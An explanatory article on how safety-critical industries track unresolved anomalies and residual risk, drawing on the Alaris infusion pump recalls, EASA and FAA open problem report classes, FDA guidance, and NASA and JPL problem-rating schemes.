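# Tracking unresolved anomalies and residual risk after deployment in safety-critical systems

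## What open anomalies and residual risk are

An anomaly is any system behaviour that departs from what requirements, design or experience led people to expect. Makers of aircraft, spacecraft, medical devices and weapons find many anomalies, and some remain when the system goes into use. An open problem report is a recorded problem that nobody has formally closed by the time of approval or release. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the chosen protective measures are in place. Engineers track both in a register (some industries call it a hazard log or hazard tracking system), which lists hazards and open problems with their ratings, owners, protective measures and acceptance decisions.

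### A pump that could stop without warning

The Alaris infusion pump delivers fluids, drugs and blood to hospital patients. On battery power, its central unit should sound one alarm when about 30 minutes of power remain and another when 5 minutes remain. On some units, neither alarm sounded before the battery ran out and every infusion stopped, according to Health Canada's *Alaris System PC Unit Models 8000 and 8015* (2016). The maker, Becton, Dickinson and Company (BD), wrote to hospitals about the fault in November 2016.

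The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later investigated what BD had told its investors, and BD settled without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Becton, Dickinson and Company* (2024), BD prepared a software fix in the same month as the letter, but could not release it without new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices. BD included the fix in an application in October 2017. The FDA found the application inadequate, partly because it lacked information on earlier software changes, and BD withdrew it, along with the fix, in June 2018. BD continued to sell new pumps with the flaw until 2020.

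In the meantime, hospitals had a mitigation, a measure that lowers the severity or likelihood of harm without necessarily removing the fault. In 2020, BD advised keeping the unit plugged in whenever possible. FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) ranks protective measures in order of priority: design changes, then automatic protections and alarms, then written warnings and training. A letter to nurses, which belongs to the last and weakest group, was being used in place of an alarm, which belongs to the second.

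By the end of 2018, BD had received reports of over 30 deaths or serious injuries. After further investigation, it counted 24 serious injuries and no deaths "potentially associated" with either the silent alarm or a second fault, an error code that could interrupt an infusion or delay its start. Exposure, the amount of use over which a fault can appear, was about 2.7 billion infusions, which gives a rate of roughly one serious injury per 110 million infusions. The rate is less reassuring than it looks because the alarm fault could not affect a pump on mains power, so the relevant exposure for that fault is the much smaller number of infusions that ran a battery down. The trade magazine MPO (2020) reported a higher FDA count of 55 injuries and one death, which covers all the faults in a later, wider recall.

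BD's list of known software flaws grew to over 160 by January 2019 and over 200 by August. In October 2019 BD told the FDA about the full list for the first time, including 37 flaws that its own experts had placed in the group with the greatest potential harm. BD had judged the pump safe to use despite the flaws. The FDA disagreed with how BD had assessed the risk and refused to let the company keep selling the pump while it worked through the list.

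The wider recall followed in February 2020 and covered 870,070 units (FDA, *Class 1 Device Recall BD Alaris System with Guardrails Suite MX*, 2020). BD offered corrected software from July 2021 and announced clearance of an updated pump two years later (BD, 2023). The FDA still listed the recall as open in July 2026, almost ten years after the first letter.

### Anomaly, hazard and risk

The silent alarm is an anomaly because somebody observed it. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Here, the hazard is an infusion that stops without anyone noticing. Risk combines the severity of a problem (how bad the worst credible outcome would be) with its likelihood.

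Regulators divide the chain into more steps. In *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes an error, which is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, from a failure, which is the inability to perform a function within specified limits. Later in the chain, the FDA distinguishes a hazard from a hazardous situation, in which people are exposed to the hazard. In the pump example, a software mistake (error) keeps an alarm from sounding (failure), a patient is relying on a pump that has stopped (hazardous situation), and the patient deteriorates (harm).

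A single anomaly can create several hazards. In October 2025, BD warned hospitals about Alaris modules that had been dropped or jarred. MedTech Dive reported that damage to the bezel assembly, which holds the pumping components in place, could cause a module to deliver too little drug, too much drug, or an unregulated flow. An entry for "damaged bezel" with only one severity rating would not distinguish between these hazards.

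A hazard can also exist without a malfunction, and this case is easier to miss. In August 2019 the FDA told BD that the alarm marking the end of an infusion was too quiet, and that BD should rank it as high priority, not medium. BD had chosen the medium ranking, so the pump was working as designed. But clinicians may not respond at once to a medium-priority alarm, and when a critical drug stops, a slow response could kill the patient. A company that filled its register only from malfunction reports would never have entered this hazard.

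Criticality describes how much the safety of the whole system depends on a part or function working, and it is measured separately from severity. The low-battery alarm has almost no criticality in a pump that stays on mains power, but when a pump is running on battery, the alarm may be the only warning that the battery is running out.

Causes also come in layers. French (2021), in *Preparing For and Reacting to Residual and Unknown Risk*, describes NASA's method, in which investigators start from the proximate cause (the event that directly produced the failure) and keep asking why until they reach root causes, including organisational ones, or run out of data. When an Alaris infusion stops without an alarm, the proximate cause of the stoppage is a flat battery, and a software flaw keeps the alarm silent. That flaw remained in 2019 because BD could not supply what the FDA needed to clear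 the fix, as its subsidiary had large gaps in its records of how the software had changed. Correcting the alarm code would not have filled those gaps or fixed the other flaws awaiting the same clearance. Sometimes investigators cannot establish a cause with confidence, which leaves an unexplained anomaly.

### Why systems go into service with known faults

Any change to a complex system can break something that used to work. The FDA therefore asks makers to run regression tests, which repeat tests the software has already passed, and to check whether a protective measure creates new hazards. For instance, adding high-priority alarms to a pump could pull a nurse away from a more urgent alarm. Close to release, leaving a minor, well-understood fault in place can be less risky than adding a fix there was no time to test.

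Testing is also too limited to find every rare fault. Suppose a fault has the same independent chance *p* of causing harm in each use, and *p* is 1 in 100 million. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls below 5% only after about 3/*p* trials, or 300 million. No laboratory runs 300 million test infusions. Hospitals ran billions, and the evidence of rare harm came from those infusions. A maker would therefore be wrong to wait for an empty list of open problems, because the system could still have faults that nobody had found.

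Delaying a spacecraft launch to resolve open problems can be expensive because launch windows are limited. *NASA's Management of the Mars Science Laboratory Project* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2011) found 1,213 open problem reports on the Curiosity rover in February 2011, nine months before the planned launch. The reports had been open for an average of 1.2 years, and the riskier ones for about 1.6. A favourable launch window to Mars opens every 26 months, and missing this one would have cost at least $570 million. The project also planned to wait until after launch to finish the software for operating the rover on Mars. The auditors were less worried by the number of open reports than by gaps in their assessment. For 71 of the 983 reports open in June 2010, managers had made no preliminary risk assessment or had not assessed the cost and schedule impact. Curiosity landed safely in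 August 2012, as the Office of Inspector General later noted, but one safe landing is weak evidence that the problems in the unassessed reports were harmless.

In hospitals, delays in fixing faults can harm patients, but a faulty pump may still be safer than no pump. When ICU Medical found a software fault in its Plum Duo pump in July 2025, the FDA advised hospitals to quarantine affected pumps until a patch arrived, unless doing so would cause a clinically meaningful shortage.

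Manufacturers also hold fixes back for the next planned update. Within months of the first Boeing 737 MAX deliveries in May 2017, Boeing's engineers discovered a discrepancy in an alert that tells pilots when the two sensors measuring the angle of the oncoming air disagree (PropertyCasualty360, *Boeing held off for months on disclosing fault alert on 737 MAX*, 2019). The alert worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator. Boeing's experts judged this acceptable until the next planned update of the display software. Senior leadership learned of the issue only after the Lion Air crash of October 2018, and a Boeing safety review board then reached the same judgement (Aviation Today, 2019). The review may have been sound, but an accident prompted it. A re-evaluation trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that forces people to review an accepted risk, and it is meant to prompt that review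 before an accident does.

Some deferrals have little to do with engineering. According to the SEC, the Alaris team narrowed its application because assembling the data for full clearance would have delayed new features it wanted to sell. The label "deferred" on a list doesn't show whether the reason was a risky fix or a sales plan. This supports the FDA's request that makers record a risk-based reason for every anomaly they leave in.

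### The states of a problem report

EASA gives a problem report four states:

- **Recorded:** someone has documented the problem.
- **Classified:** someone has put it in a category under an agreed scheme.
- **Resolved:** engineers have corrected or fully mitigated the problem and verified the result.
- **Closed:** a formal review has confirmed that the resolution works.

A report that is resolved but still awaiting its review on the day of approval counts as open.

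An anomaly report can be closed with the fault still in the product and only a workaround protecting the user, because "fully mitigated" is enough for a resolution. Closure can also apply to only one version. NASA's *Software Non-conformance Levels and Fields* notes that the agency's programmes typically close a defect for a given flight or software build and open a new record for the next one. Anyone who reads only the closed record could mistake a postponed fault for a fixed one.

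The second Alaris fault, the error code, remained after its recall ended. BD warned hospitals about it by letter in June 2017, and FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Alaris PC Unit, Model 8015* (2017) lists that recall as terminated in October 2018. BD had not corrected the software, because that fix too had depended on the application it withdrew in June. The 2020 recall included the same family of errors.

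A fault can also remain in devices in use after the manufacturer has corrected it in newer software. In December 2023 Smiths Medical began a recall of Medfusion syringe pumps, and FDA's *Smiths Medical ASD Inc. Recalls Medfusion Model 3500 Syringe Pump* lists 85,961 recalled pumps in the United States. The company had already corrected every listed fault in earlier software updates, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0863-2024*, a copy of the agency's record, but pumps still running old versions remained a danger.

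### What a register entry contains

A usable entry lets someone new to the project understand the problem, assess it and know when to review it again. The table shows an example entry for the Alaris alarm, reconstructed from the public documents rather than copied from BD's own record.

| Field | The low-battery alarm fault |
|---|---|
| Description | One or both low-battery alarms may stay silent before the pump stops |
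| Conditions of occurrence | Unit running on battery power |
| Affected version | Model 8000, software 9.5 and earlier; Model 8015, software 9.33 and earlier, and 12.1.0 |
| Cause | Software flaw |
| Severity | Serious injury or death, if the patient depends on the drug |
| Likelihood | 24 serious injuries, shared with a second fault, in about 2.7 billion infusions |
| Mitigations | Keep the unit plugged in whenever possible |
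| Owner | BD's Alaris business unit (a real entry should name a person) |
| Acceptance decision | BD assessed the pump as safe to use; the FDA rejected its method |
| Review date | A natural one: June 2018, when BD withdrew the fix |

The cause field needs care because it guides the choice of remedy. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Alaris* (2017), the record of the original 2016 warning, gives the cause as "use error", which suggests training users. For the 2020 recall, FDA gave the cause as "device design", which suggests changing the product. The 2020 recall covered five problems, so the alarm may not be the only reason the stated cause changed. But according to the SEC, BD had been treating the alarm as a software problem since November 2016.

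The last three fields are the easiest to leave out. EASA, the FDA and NASA each list what a record of an unfixed problem should hold, and between them they cover the description, the conditions, the affected item, the cause and the reasons for leaving the problem in place. None of the lists includes an owner or a review date. Those fields turn a description into something a person has to act on. The acceptance decision belongs with them. Risk acceptance is a signed decision by a named authority to operate with a stated risk, and who may sign depends on how serious the risk is. The entries also contribute to the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

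### The aviation severity scale

Civil aviation rates severity in five classes. The current American guidance is the Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced a 1988 edition. European regulators use the same five names, and Bentley (2024) quotes their wording for the two mildest classes.

| Class | Effect of the failure condition |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft |
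| Hazardous | A large reduction in safety margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people on board |
| Major | A significant reduction in safety margins or a significant rise in crew workload, possibly with injuries |
| Minor | No significant reduction in safety; the crew can easily cope |
| No safety effect | No effect on safety, for example no change in what the aircraft can do or in crew workload |

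The classes apply to failure conditions, meaning effects on the aircraft and the people in it, not the faults that cause them. A one-line coding mistake can cause a catastrophic failure condition, while a failed computer can have no safety effect if another takes over.

Severity terms do not carry over safely between industries because their definitions can differ. NASA's scale for software defects also has "catastrophic" as its highest class, but that class includes the loss of a primary mission capability even when nobody is hurt. NASA also lowers the rating of a degraded essential capability to moderate if operators have a known workaround. In one of its examples, automated commanding fails and operators send the commands by hand. The moderate rating holds only while there are enough operators with enough time to do this.

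## Classifying a problem that is still open

The severity classes rate effects on an aircraft, but many of the problem reports on a manufacturer's list describe no effect. A report may concern a warning that comes on late, a test that nobody ran, or a wrong page reference in a design document. Europe and the United States have nearly identical schemes for sorting these reports in civil aviation. EASA published AMC 20-189 in 2020, and the FAA published AC 20-189, *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)*, in 2022.

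Neither document is compulsory, and a company may use another method if the regulator accepts it. The scheme covers airborne electronic systems, including their software, that could cause or contribute to a failure condition rated Major or worse. The two agencies wrote it because the existing guidance for systems, software and electronic hardware was inconsistent and incomplete.

### The four classes

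The lowest class is named after life-cycle data, the documents and records that development produces, such as requirements, designs and test results. The table summarizes the official definitions and adds an invented example of each class.

| Class | What belongs in it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A problem that could contribute to a failure condition rated Major or worse, or could affect whether the aircraft meets the operating rules | A display can show the wrong altitude without a warning |
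| Functional | A problem that affects or could affect a function, with at most a Minor effect on safety | A cabin temperature reading freezes until someone resets it |
| Process | A departure from the development process that cannot affect safety or function | A reviewer checked a document on time but signed the record a week late |
| Life-cycle data | A deficiency in a document or record, with no process failure behind it | A design document cites the wrong page of another document |

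A problem report that fits several classes gets only the highest one. EASA gives the example of a missing or incorrect requirement. Requirements are life-cycle data, which the lowest class covers, but an engineer may use that class only after ruling out Significant, Functional and Process, in that order. If the missing requirement concerned the engine fire warning, the report could be Significant even though the correction is one line of text.

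An older industry scheme had overlapping classes. Its Type 1A normally held problems with a minor effect on safety, but EASA noted that some companies may also have used it for problems linked to Major failure conditions. An aircraft maker reading two suppliers' lists could not have told from the label which meaning applied. During the consultation, the helicopter maker Sikorsky asked how the new guidance affected the old scheme. In EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2018-09* (2020), the regulators replied that the new classes are more intuitive and encouraged the whole industry to adopt them.

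Giving each report a single class can hide process failures. Suppose a team missed a Significant display fault because it skipped a review. The summary that goes to the aircraft maker has to describe the extent of a process failure only for reports in the Process class, so it may not mention the skipped review. Anyone who judges a supplier's working methods by counting its Process reports will therefore undercount the failures. EASA tells companies to correct any systemic process issues behind problems recorded after approval, but they have to look for those issues separately.

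### A requirement that nobody verified

Suppose a warning must sound within two seconds, and the team never finished testing whether it does. Nothing has malfunctioned, but the team missed a step in its own plan. This seems like a Process problem, and a manager with a deadline has a strong incentive to classify it as one.

Under EASA's guidance, a report qualifies as Process only if the lapse cannot affect safety or function. Nobody knows whether it can until the test is finished, so the report belongs in Significant or Functional. For the late warning, the choice between them depends on what could happen if the warning failed to sound in time.

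The old scheme was weaker here because its nearest equivalent class, Type 3A, referred to a "significant deviation" from plans or standards. That wording emphasizes how far the team strayed from its plan. One untested requirement among several thousand is a tiny deviation, but that requirement could be essential to keeping the aircraft in the air. The new wording makes the possible effect decisive and puts the burden of proof on the company. For every report placed below Functional, the company must justify in the summary its claim that the error cannot have a safety or functional effect, and it is not enough to say that no effect has been seen.

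This rule covers a known gap in testing. An unexplained malfunction is harder to rate because engineers may not know what else its cause could do.

### From the engine to the aircraft

Suppliers often cannot know how serious a fault in their product is, because the effect depends on the aircraft, and they may sell the same engine or display for several aircraft. If a problem could be either Functional or Significant depending on the installation, EASA and the FAA therefore tell every company except the one seeking approval for the aircraft to classify it as Significant.

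EASA illustrates the rule with an engine that loses some or all of its thrust. Engine makers classify this as a Minor Engine Effect. That is reasonable for the engine alone, because an engine that merely stops has not broken apart or caught fire. The effect on the aircraft may be much worse, so the report is Significant unless the engine maker can confirm that this effect is no more than Minor.

FAA's *CAAM lessons learned* describes a team of engine and aeroplane manufacturers that classed complete loss of thrust in flight, along with fatalities and loss of the aircraft, as the most severe events in its data. All engines can lose thrust even when each has its own separate parts, so a rating that considers one engine at a time can miss the risk. Traves (1986), in *Independent Orbiter Assessment*, cited an Eastern Airlines L-1011 that lost all three engines in flight because oil leaked from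 each of them.

A problem's class can change along the supply chain. Suppose that engine-control software can briefly cut thrust when a sensor signal drops out and returns. This example is invented, but its classes follow the guidance.

| Who classifies the report | What the company knows | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Software supplier | The program can cut thrust; the effect depends on the engine and aircraft | Significant |
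| Engine maker | Loss of thrust is Minor for the engine; its effect on each aircraft is unconfirmed | Significant |
| Maker of aircraft A | Both engines share the sensor signal and could lose thrust together during take-off | Significant |
| Maker of aircraft B | Each engine has its own signal, and tests show a dip in one engine that the crew can easily handle | Functional |

The software is the same in every row. The maker of aircraft B can lower the class because it has information that the suppliers lacked, and such differences between companies are expected under the guidance. But the lower class depends on the separate signals, so if a later redesign feeds both engines from one sensor, the report becomes Significant again without any change to the software. Engine makers usually record such assumptions in the manual for installing or operating the engine, so someone redesigning the aircraft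 has to read that manual to learn that the class depended on them.

When a company classifies a problem, it may count a mitigation that it controls, but it may count one that another company controls only after validating it with that company. The engine maker in the example cannot lower the class by assuming that the aircraft's computers will compensate for the lost thrust. Under this rule, BD could not have counted "keep the unit plugged in" as a mitigation for the Alaris pump without first checking with hospitals that staff could do so.

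The supplier rule will produce false alarms. An aircraft maker may spend time on dozens of Significant reports that turn out to be harmless on its aircraft, and reviewers who see too many may start to skim. Classifying a problem too low is worse, because the report may never reach the aircraft maker. A supplier whose equipment has its own approval, separate from any aircraft, may leave Process and Life-cycle data reports out of its summary if they are not needed to approve the installation.

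### What the summary report contains

The summary gives the aircraft maker the information it needs to check the supplier's rating. For every open report, it identifies the problem and the affected part or process, describes the problem in terms the recipient can understand, and states the conditions under which it occurs. It also gives the class and any known relationships with other open reports. The rest depends on the class:

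- **Significant:** the mitigations or arguments that make the effect acceptable, and any limits on how crews may use the equipment.
- **Functional:** the mitigations or arguments that bring the effect down to Minor or none, and any limits on use.
- **Process:** how far the company departed from its process.
- **Process and everything lower:** why the error cannot affect safety or function.

A Functional entry can describe a fault that would be Major without its mitigation. The class alone doesn't distinguish this fault from a harmless one, so a reader who filters the list for Significant reports will miss it. The guidance allows extra classes, so the company could create a subclass for such cases, but it does not have to.

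The relationships between reports need similar care. Suppose one report describes a main display that can freeze for a few seconds, and another describes a standby display that can be slow to start. Each problem is Functional if the other display works. Together, they could leave the pilots with no display, and an engineer who assessed them separately would not notice. When assessing each report, engineers are supposed to consider such links, as well as the underlying technical cause of any Significant or Functional problem.

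The class of an open problem report determines how much the company has to prove. A Significant report can remain open at approval if sufficient mitigation or justification exists. Otherwise, it should be resolved beforehand.

### The FDA's list of unresolved anomalies

Makers of medical devices prepare a comparable list for the regulator. In its 2023 software guidance, which is also non-binding, the FDA asks for five items on each unresolved anomaly:

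- a description of the anomaly
- how the company discovered it and, where possible, its root causes
- an evaluation of its impact on safety and effectiveness, including how operators use the device
- the outcome of that evaluation
- a risk-based reason for not fixing it, in line with the company's risk management plan.

The list has no equivalent of Significant or Functional. The FDA recommends considering a standard system for classifying defects, such as SW91, but SW91 sorts defects by type and does not rate their severity. A rounding error in a dose calculation and a rounding error on a battery display could fall under the same type, although only the first could cause an overdose. The maker has to evaluate each anomaly, whatever its type, against the device's intended use.

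An aviation engineer can sort hundreds of reports by class before reading them, but the FDA's format does not allow this. The most dangerous flaws on BD's Alaris list stood out only because BD had ranked the list itself. But the FDA's format requires a separate evaluation of every entry, which makes it harder to use a label to avoid scrutiny.

The two lists also differ in which problems they include. An aviation report stays on the list until someone formally closes it. The FDA defines an unresolved anomaly as a defect that remains because the maker "deemed it appropriate not to correct or fix" it. Read literally, that definition excludes a fault that engineers noticed but never discussed. Requiring a reason for leaving each defect unfixed helps to close this loophole, because nobody can complete an entry without making a decision. The aviation summary does not require that reason. A supplier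 must explain why the fault's effect is acceptable, but it could decline to make an easy fix and still submit a complete summary.

Users may not see any of this. The FDA says makers should tell users about mitigations or workarounds "where appropriate", and should refer in the application to any notices or labelling they have sent or plan to send. A nurse may therefore be told to restart a pump after a certain error, but not which fault causes the error or why the maker left the fault unfixed.

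### When someone can trigger the fault deliberately

A fault that is harmless because it is rare may become dangerous if an attacker learns how to cause it. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) therefore suggests adding a security assessment to the evaluation of each unresolved anomaly. This February 2026 edition replaced one from June 2025. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) classes the revision as a type the FDA uses for minor changes and clarifications, made here to match new quality rules.

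The FDA describes a clinician who encounters an unknown anomaly during normal use. The manufacturer judges the risk acceptable because the anomaly appears only sporadically. An attacker could look for the same anomaly and find a way to trigger it continuously, which could change that judgement.

The rating could change greatly if an attacker can trigger the fault deliberately. Suppose the fault interrupts one infusion in a million, and hospitals run 10,000 infusions a day on the affected pumps. They would expect 10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01 interruptions a day, or one every 100 days. An attacker who could trigger the fault on every pump could interrupt all 10,000 infusions in a day. The original estimate might be accurate for accidental failures, but it would be useless for judging the risk of an attack.

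The FDA says companies cannot estimate the likelihood of a cyberattack from historical data or modelling. They should instead assess exploitability, meaning how easily someone could make use of the weakness. Exploitability can increase over time, so if a tester hired to attack a device succeeds before release, the FDA expects criminals to find the attack easier as the device ages. Companies should also check whether the anomaly matches any category in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of weaknesses that can make software vulnerable.

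An attack can also make an anomaly more severe by triggering it on many devices at once. One bedside monitor that restarts is an inconvenience if a nurse is nearby. The FDA gives the example of all the monitors on a hospital network restarting at once, with too few staff to watch every patient. Evaluating a single monitor would not reveal this risk. If an anomaly has security implications, the maker's application should include its criteria and reasons for how it addressed them.

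### NASA's categories rate parts

NASA's criticality categories classify components rather than problems. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident listed the five categories that the Space Shuttle programme used.

| Category | What happens if the part fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of life or vehicle |
| 1R | Loss of life or vehicle if the backup fails too |
| 2 | Loss of the mission |
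| 2R | Loss of the mission if the backup fails too |
| 3 | Anything else |

Engineers assigned a category by working through the ways each component could fail, assuming the most adverse conditions. They could do this before any problem had occurred. A Criticality 1 part needed a waiver before NASA could use it and went on a Critical Items List, which recorded the case for keeping the design. The categories are useful for deciding how carefully to inspect a part and how far up the organisation to report its anomalies. The commission criticised NASA for leaving them out of technicians' instructions, because a technician working on a Criticality 1 part should know to take extra care.

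A component's criticality category does not show how serious a particular problem with it is. Suppose a Criticality 1 valve has a misspelled label, and a Criticality 3 cabin fan has a motor that can overheat and start a fire. A manager who sorted the problem list by criticality would deal with the misspelling first. In the aviation scheme, the misspelling would be classified as Life-cycle data and the motor problem as Significant.

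The shuttle's rules allowed something close to the fan example. Traves, a reliability manager at McDonnell Douglas, reviewed them for NASA after the Challenger accident. Under one rule, analysts documented the hazards of a fluid leak separately and did not count them toward the part's criticality, so a part that could leak flammable fluid could keep a low category. Traves recommended using the worst-case category wherever leaking fluid could meet an ignition source.

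Even a correct category can mislead someone who is assessing a fault. The R in 1R means that the design includes a backup, but a problem report may be about the failure of that backup. If one of two redundant valves has stuck, the other is effectively a Criticality 1 part until someone repairs the first, although both are still listed as 1R. An incorrect category is worse. Most problem reports on the shuttle's booster joint, where the O-rings failed, listed it as 1R when its official category was 1, which may have led some managers to believe that it had a backup.

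NASA also gave each shuttle part a second rating that took its backups into account. A part could be 1R for its function and 3 as hardware, which made it both life-essential and non-essential on paper. According to Traves, this "1R/3" rating let parts drop off the Critical Items List automatically if they passed three tests:

- Technicians were capable of checking the backups between flights.
- The crew could readily detect the loss of a backup during flight.
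- No single credible event, such as contamination or an explosion, could disable all the backups.

Each test had a weakness. A backup that can be checked may never be checked. The crew might detect a loss too late to respond. Analysts had to ignore fire when they considered single events that could disable every backup. Parts that passed needed no written case for keeping their design, and senior programme managers did not automatically see them. Traves proposed a single rating with the number of independent paths in brackets, so 1R(3) would mean a life-essential function with three ways to perform it. Programme managers would then have to approve each removal from the list.

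Traves also found that ratings went out of date. A design change, a new inspection procedure or a run of failures could turn a low-risk part into a high-risk one without anyone revising its entry. A category copied into a problem report will go out of date in the same way, so it is safer for the report to refer to the current Critical Items List and give the problem its own rating.

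## Rating a problem whose cause is unknown

The aviation classes depend on what a fault could do, which is hard to judge when its cause is unknown. Engineers also cannot be sure that a repair has removed a cause they never found. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) therefore gave each problem report two ratings, one for the damage the problem could do and one for how well the team understands the cause and trusts the fix. NASA's *Risk Rating of Problem/Failure Reports* describes the method and lists Viking, Voyager, Galileo and Magellan among the missions that used it.

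### JPL's two ratings

The failure effect rating runs from 1 to 3 and describes what the problem would have done if it had occurred in flight:

- **1, negligible:** no appreciable loss of function, or slightly worse data.
- **2, significant:** an appreciable loss of function or data, serious operating difficulties, a shorter working life, or a significant effect on safety.
- **3, major:** a major loss of mission performance, or a catastrophic effect on safety.

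Engineers ignore redundancy when they choose this rating. If a radio fails and the spacecraft carries a spare, they rate the failure as if there were no spare. This makes particular sense when the fault is unexplained, because the spare is often an identical unit and may have the same fault. On the shuttle, by contrast, parts essential to life could be removed from the Critical Items List because they had backups.

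The second rating runs from 1 to 4, and a higher number means less confidence.

| Rating | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known with confidence | In place and verified |
| 2 | Not known with confidence | Considered effective in preventing the observed symptom |
| 3 | Known with confidence | Doubts remain, or the fix treats only the symptom |
| 4 | Not known with confidence | Effectiveness uncertain |

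A report with an effect of 2 or 3 and a confidence rating of 3 or 4 is a "Red Flag" report. The project can still close it, but the project manager has to sign for the remaining risk, and so does the contractor's project manager if there is one. NASA's *Pre-Flight Problem/Failure Reporting Procedures* (1996) describes a similar scheme at Goddard Space Flight Center, where the project manager could not delegate the signature. At JPL, each Red Flag report also includes a written statement of the symptom, cause, effect, possible impact on the mission, corrective action and reason for accepting the risk.

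Managers discuss Red Flag reports at later formal reviews and list them in monthly reports. They also have to evaluate the reports as a set, and the reviews before shipping and before launch cover the set's contribution to mission risk. Suppose ten Red Flag problems each have an independent 2% chance of ending the mission. Each might look acceptable alone, but the chance that at least one ends the mission is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

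Red Flags make up less than 5% of reports, so a project with 1,200 reports would have fewer than 60 for its manager to study. Treating this figure as a quota would be harmful, because a team with 80 doubtful fixes should flag all 80. An unrated report cannot be flagged, so JPL's rules also require a review and a rating for any unrated report that has been open for 60 days.

Reliability specialists independently check the ratings. On one mission, they changed the risk ratings on 25% of contractors' reports, according to NASA's *Problem/Failure Report Independent Review/Approval*. A quarter of those changes, or about 6% of all the reports, involved major issues. This suggests that the ratings depend heavily on who assigns them. NASA does not say whether the specialists raised or lowered the ratings, so the figure is not evidence that contractors were too lenient.

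NASA calls the method "time-proven", but the list of missions shows only that projects found it workable. A better test would compare how often flagged and unflagged problems recurred in flight, and NASA gives no such comparison.

### Rating three faults

The following faults are invented. They all belong to a spacecraft that will fire its engine to enter orbit around Mars.

A radio transmitter cuts out during a cold test. Engineers find a cracked solder joint, repair it and repeat the test successfully. Without a transmitter the mission would return no data, so the effect rating is 3, even though the spacecraft carries a spare. The team knows the cause and has verified the repair, so the confidence rating is 1 and the report is not a Red Flag.

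A thruster valve leaks slightly because particles from the fuel line are holding its seal open. The team flushes the line and the leak stops, but nobody can check for remaining particles without dismantling the propulsion system. A leak in flight would waste fuel and shorten the mission, so the effect rating is 2. The cause is known but the fix is doubtful, so the confidence rating is 3. This report is a Red Flag, although the fault is less severe than the transmitter's.

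The main computer restarts by itself once in 200 rehearsals of the engine firing, and the team cannot make it happen again. A restart during the real firing could lose the spacecraft, so the effect rating is 3. The team doesn't know the cause and has no fix it can trust, so the confidence rating is 4, and the report is a Red Flag.

The team can easily remove this last flag by blaming the restart on a loose cable in the test equipment. JPL gives faults in test equipment an effect rating of 1, provided that the team corrects the cause and the spacecraft hardware then passes the test it failed. With that rating, the project manager no longer has to sign, so it matters how much evidence the team needs before it can blame the cable.

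### Faults that nobody can reproduce

The *Failure Review Board Guidance Document* (Hecht, 2011), which the Aerospace Corporation produced with major US space contractors, calls a fault like the restart an unverified failure. The symptoms of such a failure disappear before anyone can tell whether they came from the spacecraft or the test equipment. Hecht counts it as a threat to the spacecraft. Under that approach, the team needs positive evidence that the cable caused the restart, not just the lack of a better explanation.

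Sometimes a fault can't be reproduced because somebody destroyed the evidence. Unplugging and reconnecting a cable can fix a poor contact and leave no sign of it. If a technician loosens a bolt without measuring its tightness, nobody can tell later whether it was tight. The Goddard handbook *Guideline for Forming and Operating Failure Review Boards and Anomaly Review Boards* (Leitner, 2019) therefore tells staff to stop work and record the state of the hardware, software, test equipment and room before they begin troubleshooting.

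Leitner also has a "cannot duplicate" label, for faults the team cannot reproduce within the project's resources. A team with a week and one test bench will use this label more often than a team with a year and five benches, so it should not be treated as reassurance.

Hecht includes a checklist for closing a problem whose direct cause is unknown. Among other things, it asks:

- how long the item has since run without trouble
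- which tests the team considered but skipped because of cost, schedule or risk, and how likely each was to reveal the cause
- which functions could have failed during the anomaly without anyone noticing, because of how the test was set up.

In the computer example, the team might find when answering the last question that the restart could also have erased stored commands, a possibility the rehearsal did not cover. They would then have to consider this second effect, even though nobody had observed it.

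Investigators under pressure to finish may offer a "most probable cause". Hecht defines a probable cause as one that is very likely but not fully proven. JPL's rating of 1 requires a cause determined with confidence by analysis or test, so plausibility alone is not enough. Leitner asks boards that do not find a cause to admit that they could not fulfil their charter, list the remaining explanations and state whether they are submitting a risk for the project to manage.

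### An unknown cause with a trusted fix

The weak point in JPL's scheme is the confidence rating of 2, which applies when the cause of a problem is unknown but the team considers the fix effective. A problem with this rating never becomes a Red Flag, even when the fault could end the mission.

Suppose the team replaces the computer's power supply, runs 20 more rehearsals and sees no restart. If engineers consider the fix effective, they can change the confidence rating from 4 to 2, which removes the flag. But as Hecht warns, the absence of a failure after a repair does not prove that the repair worked. The restart had appeared only once in 200 rehearsals, and at that rate the chance of 20 clean rehearsals without any repair is 0.995^20, or about 90%.

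JPL's two definitions of a 2 also differ. The summary chart describes it as having "no possibility of recurrence", while under the full definition it means only that the fix prevents the observed symptom. A new power supply might stop the restarts while an undiscovered fault continues to corrupt the computer's memory.

A team can get a better rating by knowing less. A team that knows the cause but treats only the symptom gets a 3, which produces a Red Flag if the effect is serious, while a team that treats the same symptom without finding the cause can claim a 2. The first team might have avoided the flag by ending its investigation earlier.

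Goddard's 1996 procedure had the same gap and was more confusing. Its table said that a problem rated 2 might recur, but the form's instructions said it could not. The instructions also described the fix for a problem rated 4 as certain, probably by mistake. An engineer who trusted the fix but didn't know the cause could therefore match the problem to either rating, and only a 4 could produce a Red Flag.

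As a partial safeguard, JPL had the project's systems engineers review every report with an unknown cause, whether or not it was a Red Flag, so someone else could challenge the claim that the fix was certain. But the project manager did not have to sign for the risk and might see the problem only in a routine status report.

Leitner's handbook defines a Red Flag as a report for which the team cannot determine or correct the root cause, or cannot verify or reproduce the failure, so the team's confidence in a fix no longer removes the flag. Severity matters earlier, because a problem enters this reporting system only if it may pose a significant risk to the mission. The stricter rule will probably produce more flags, but when a fault could end a mission, that seems better than relying on the confidence of the team that made the repair.

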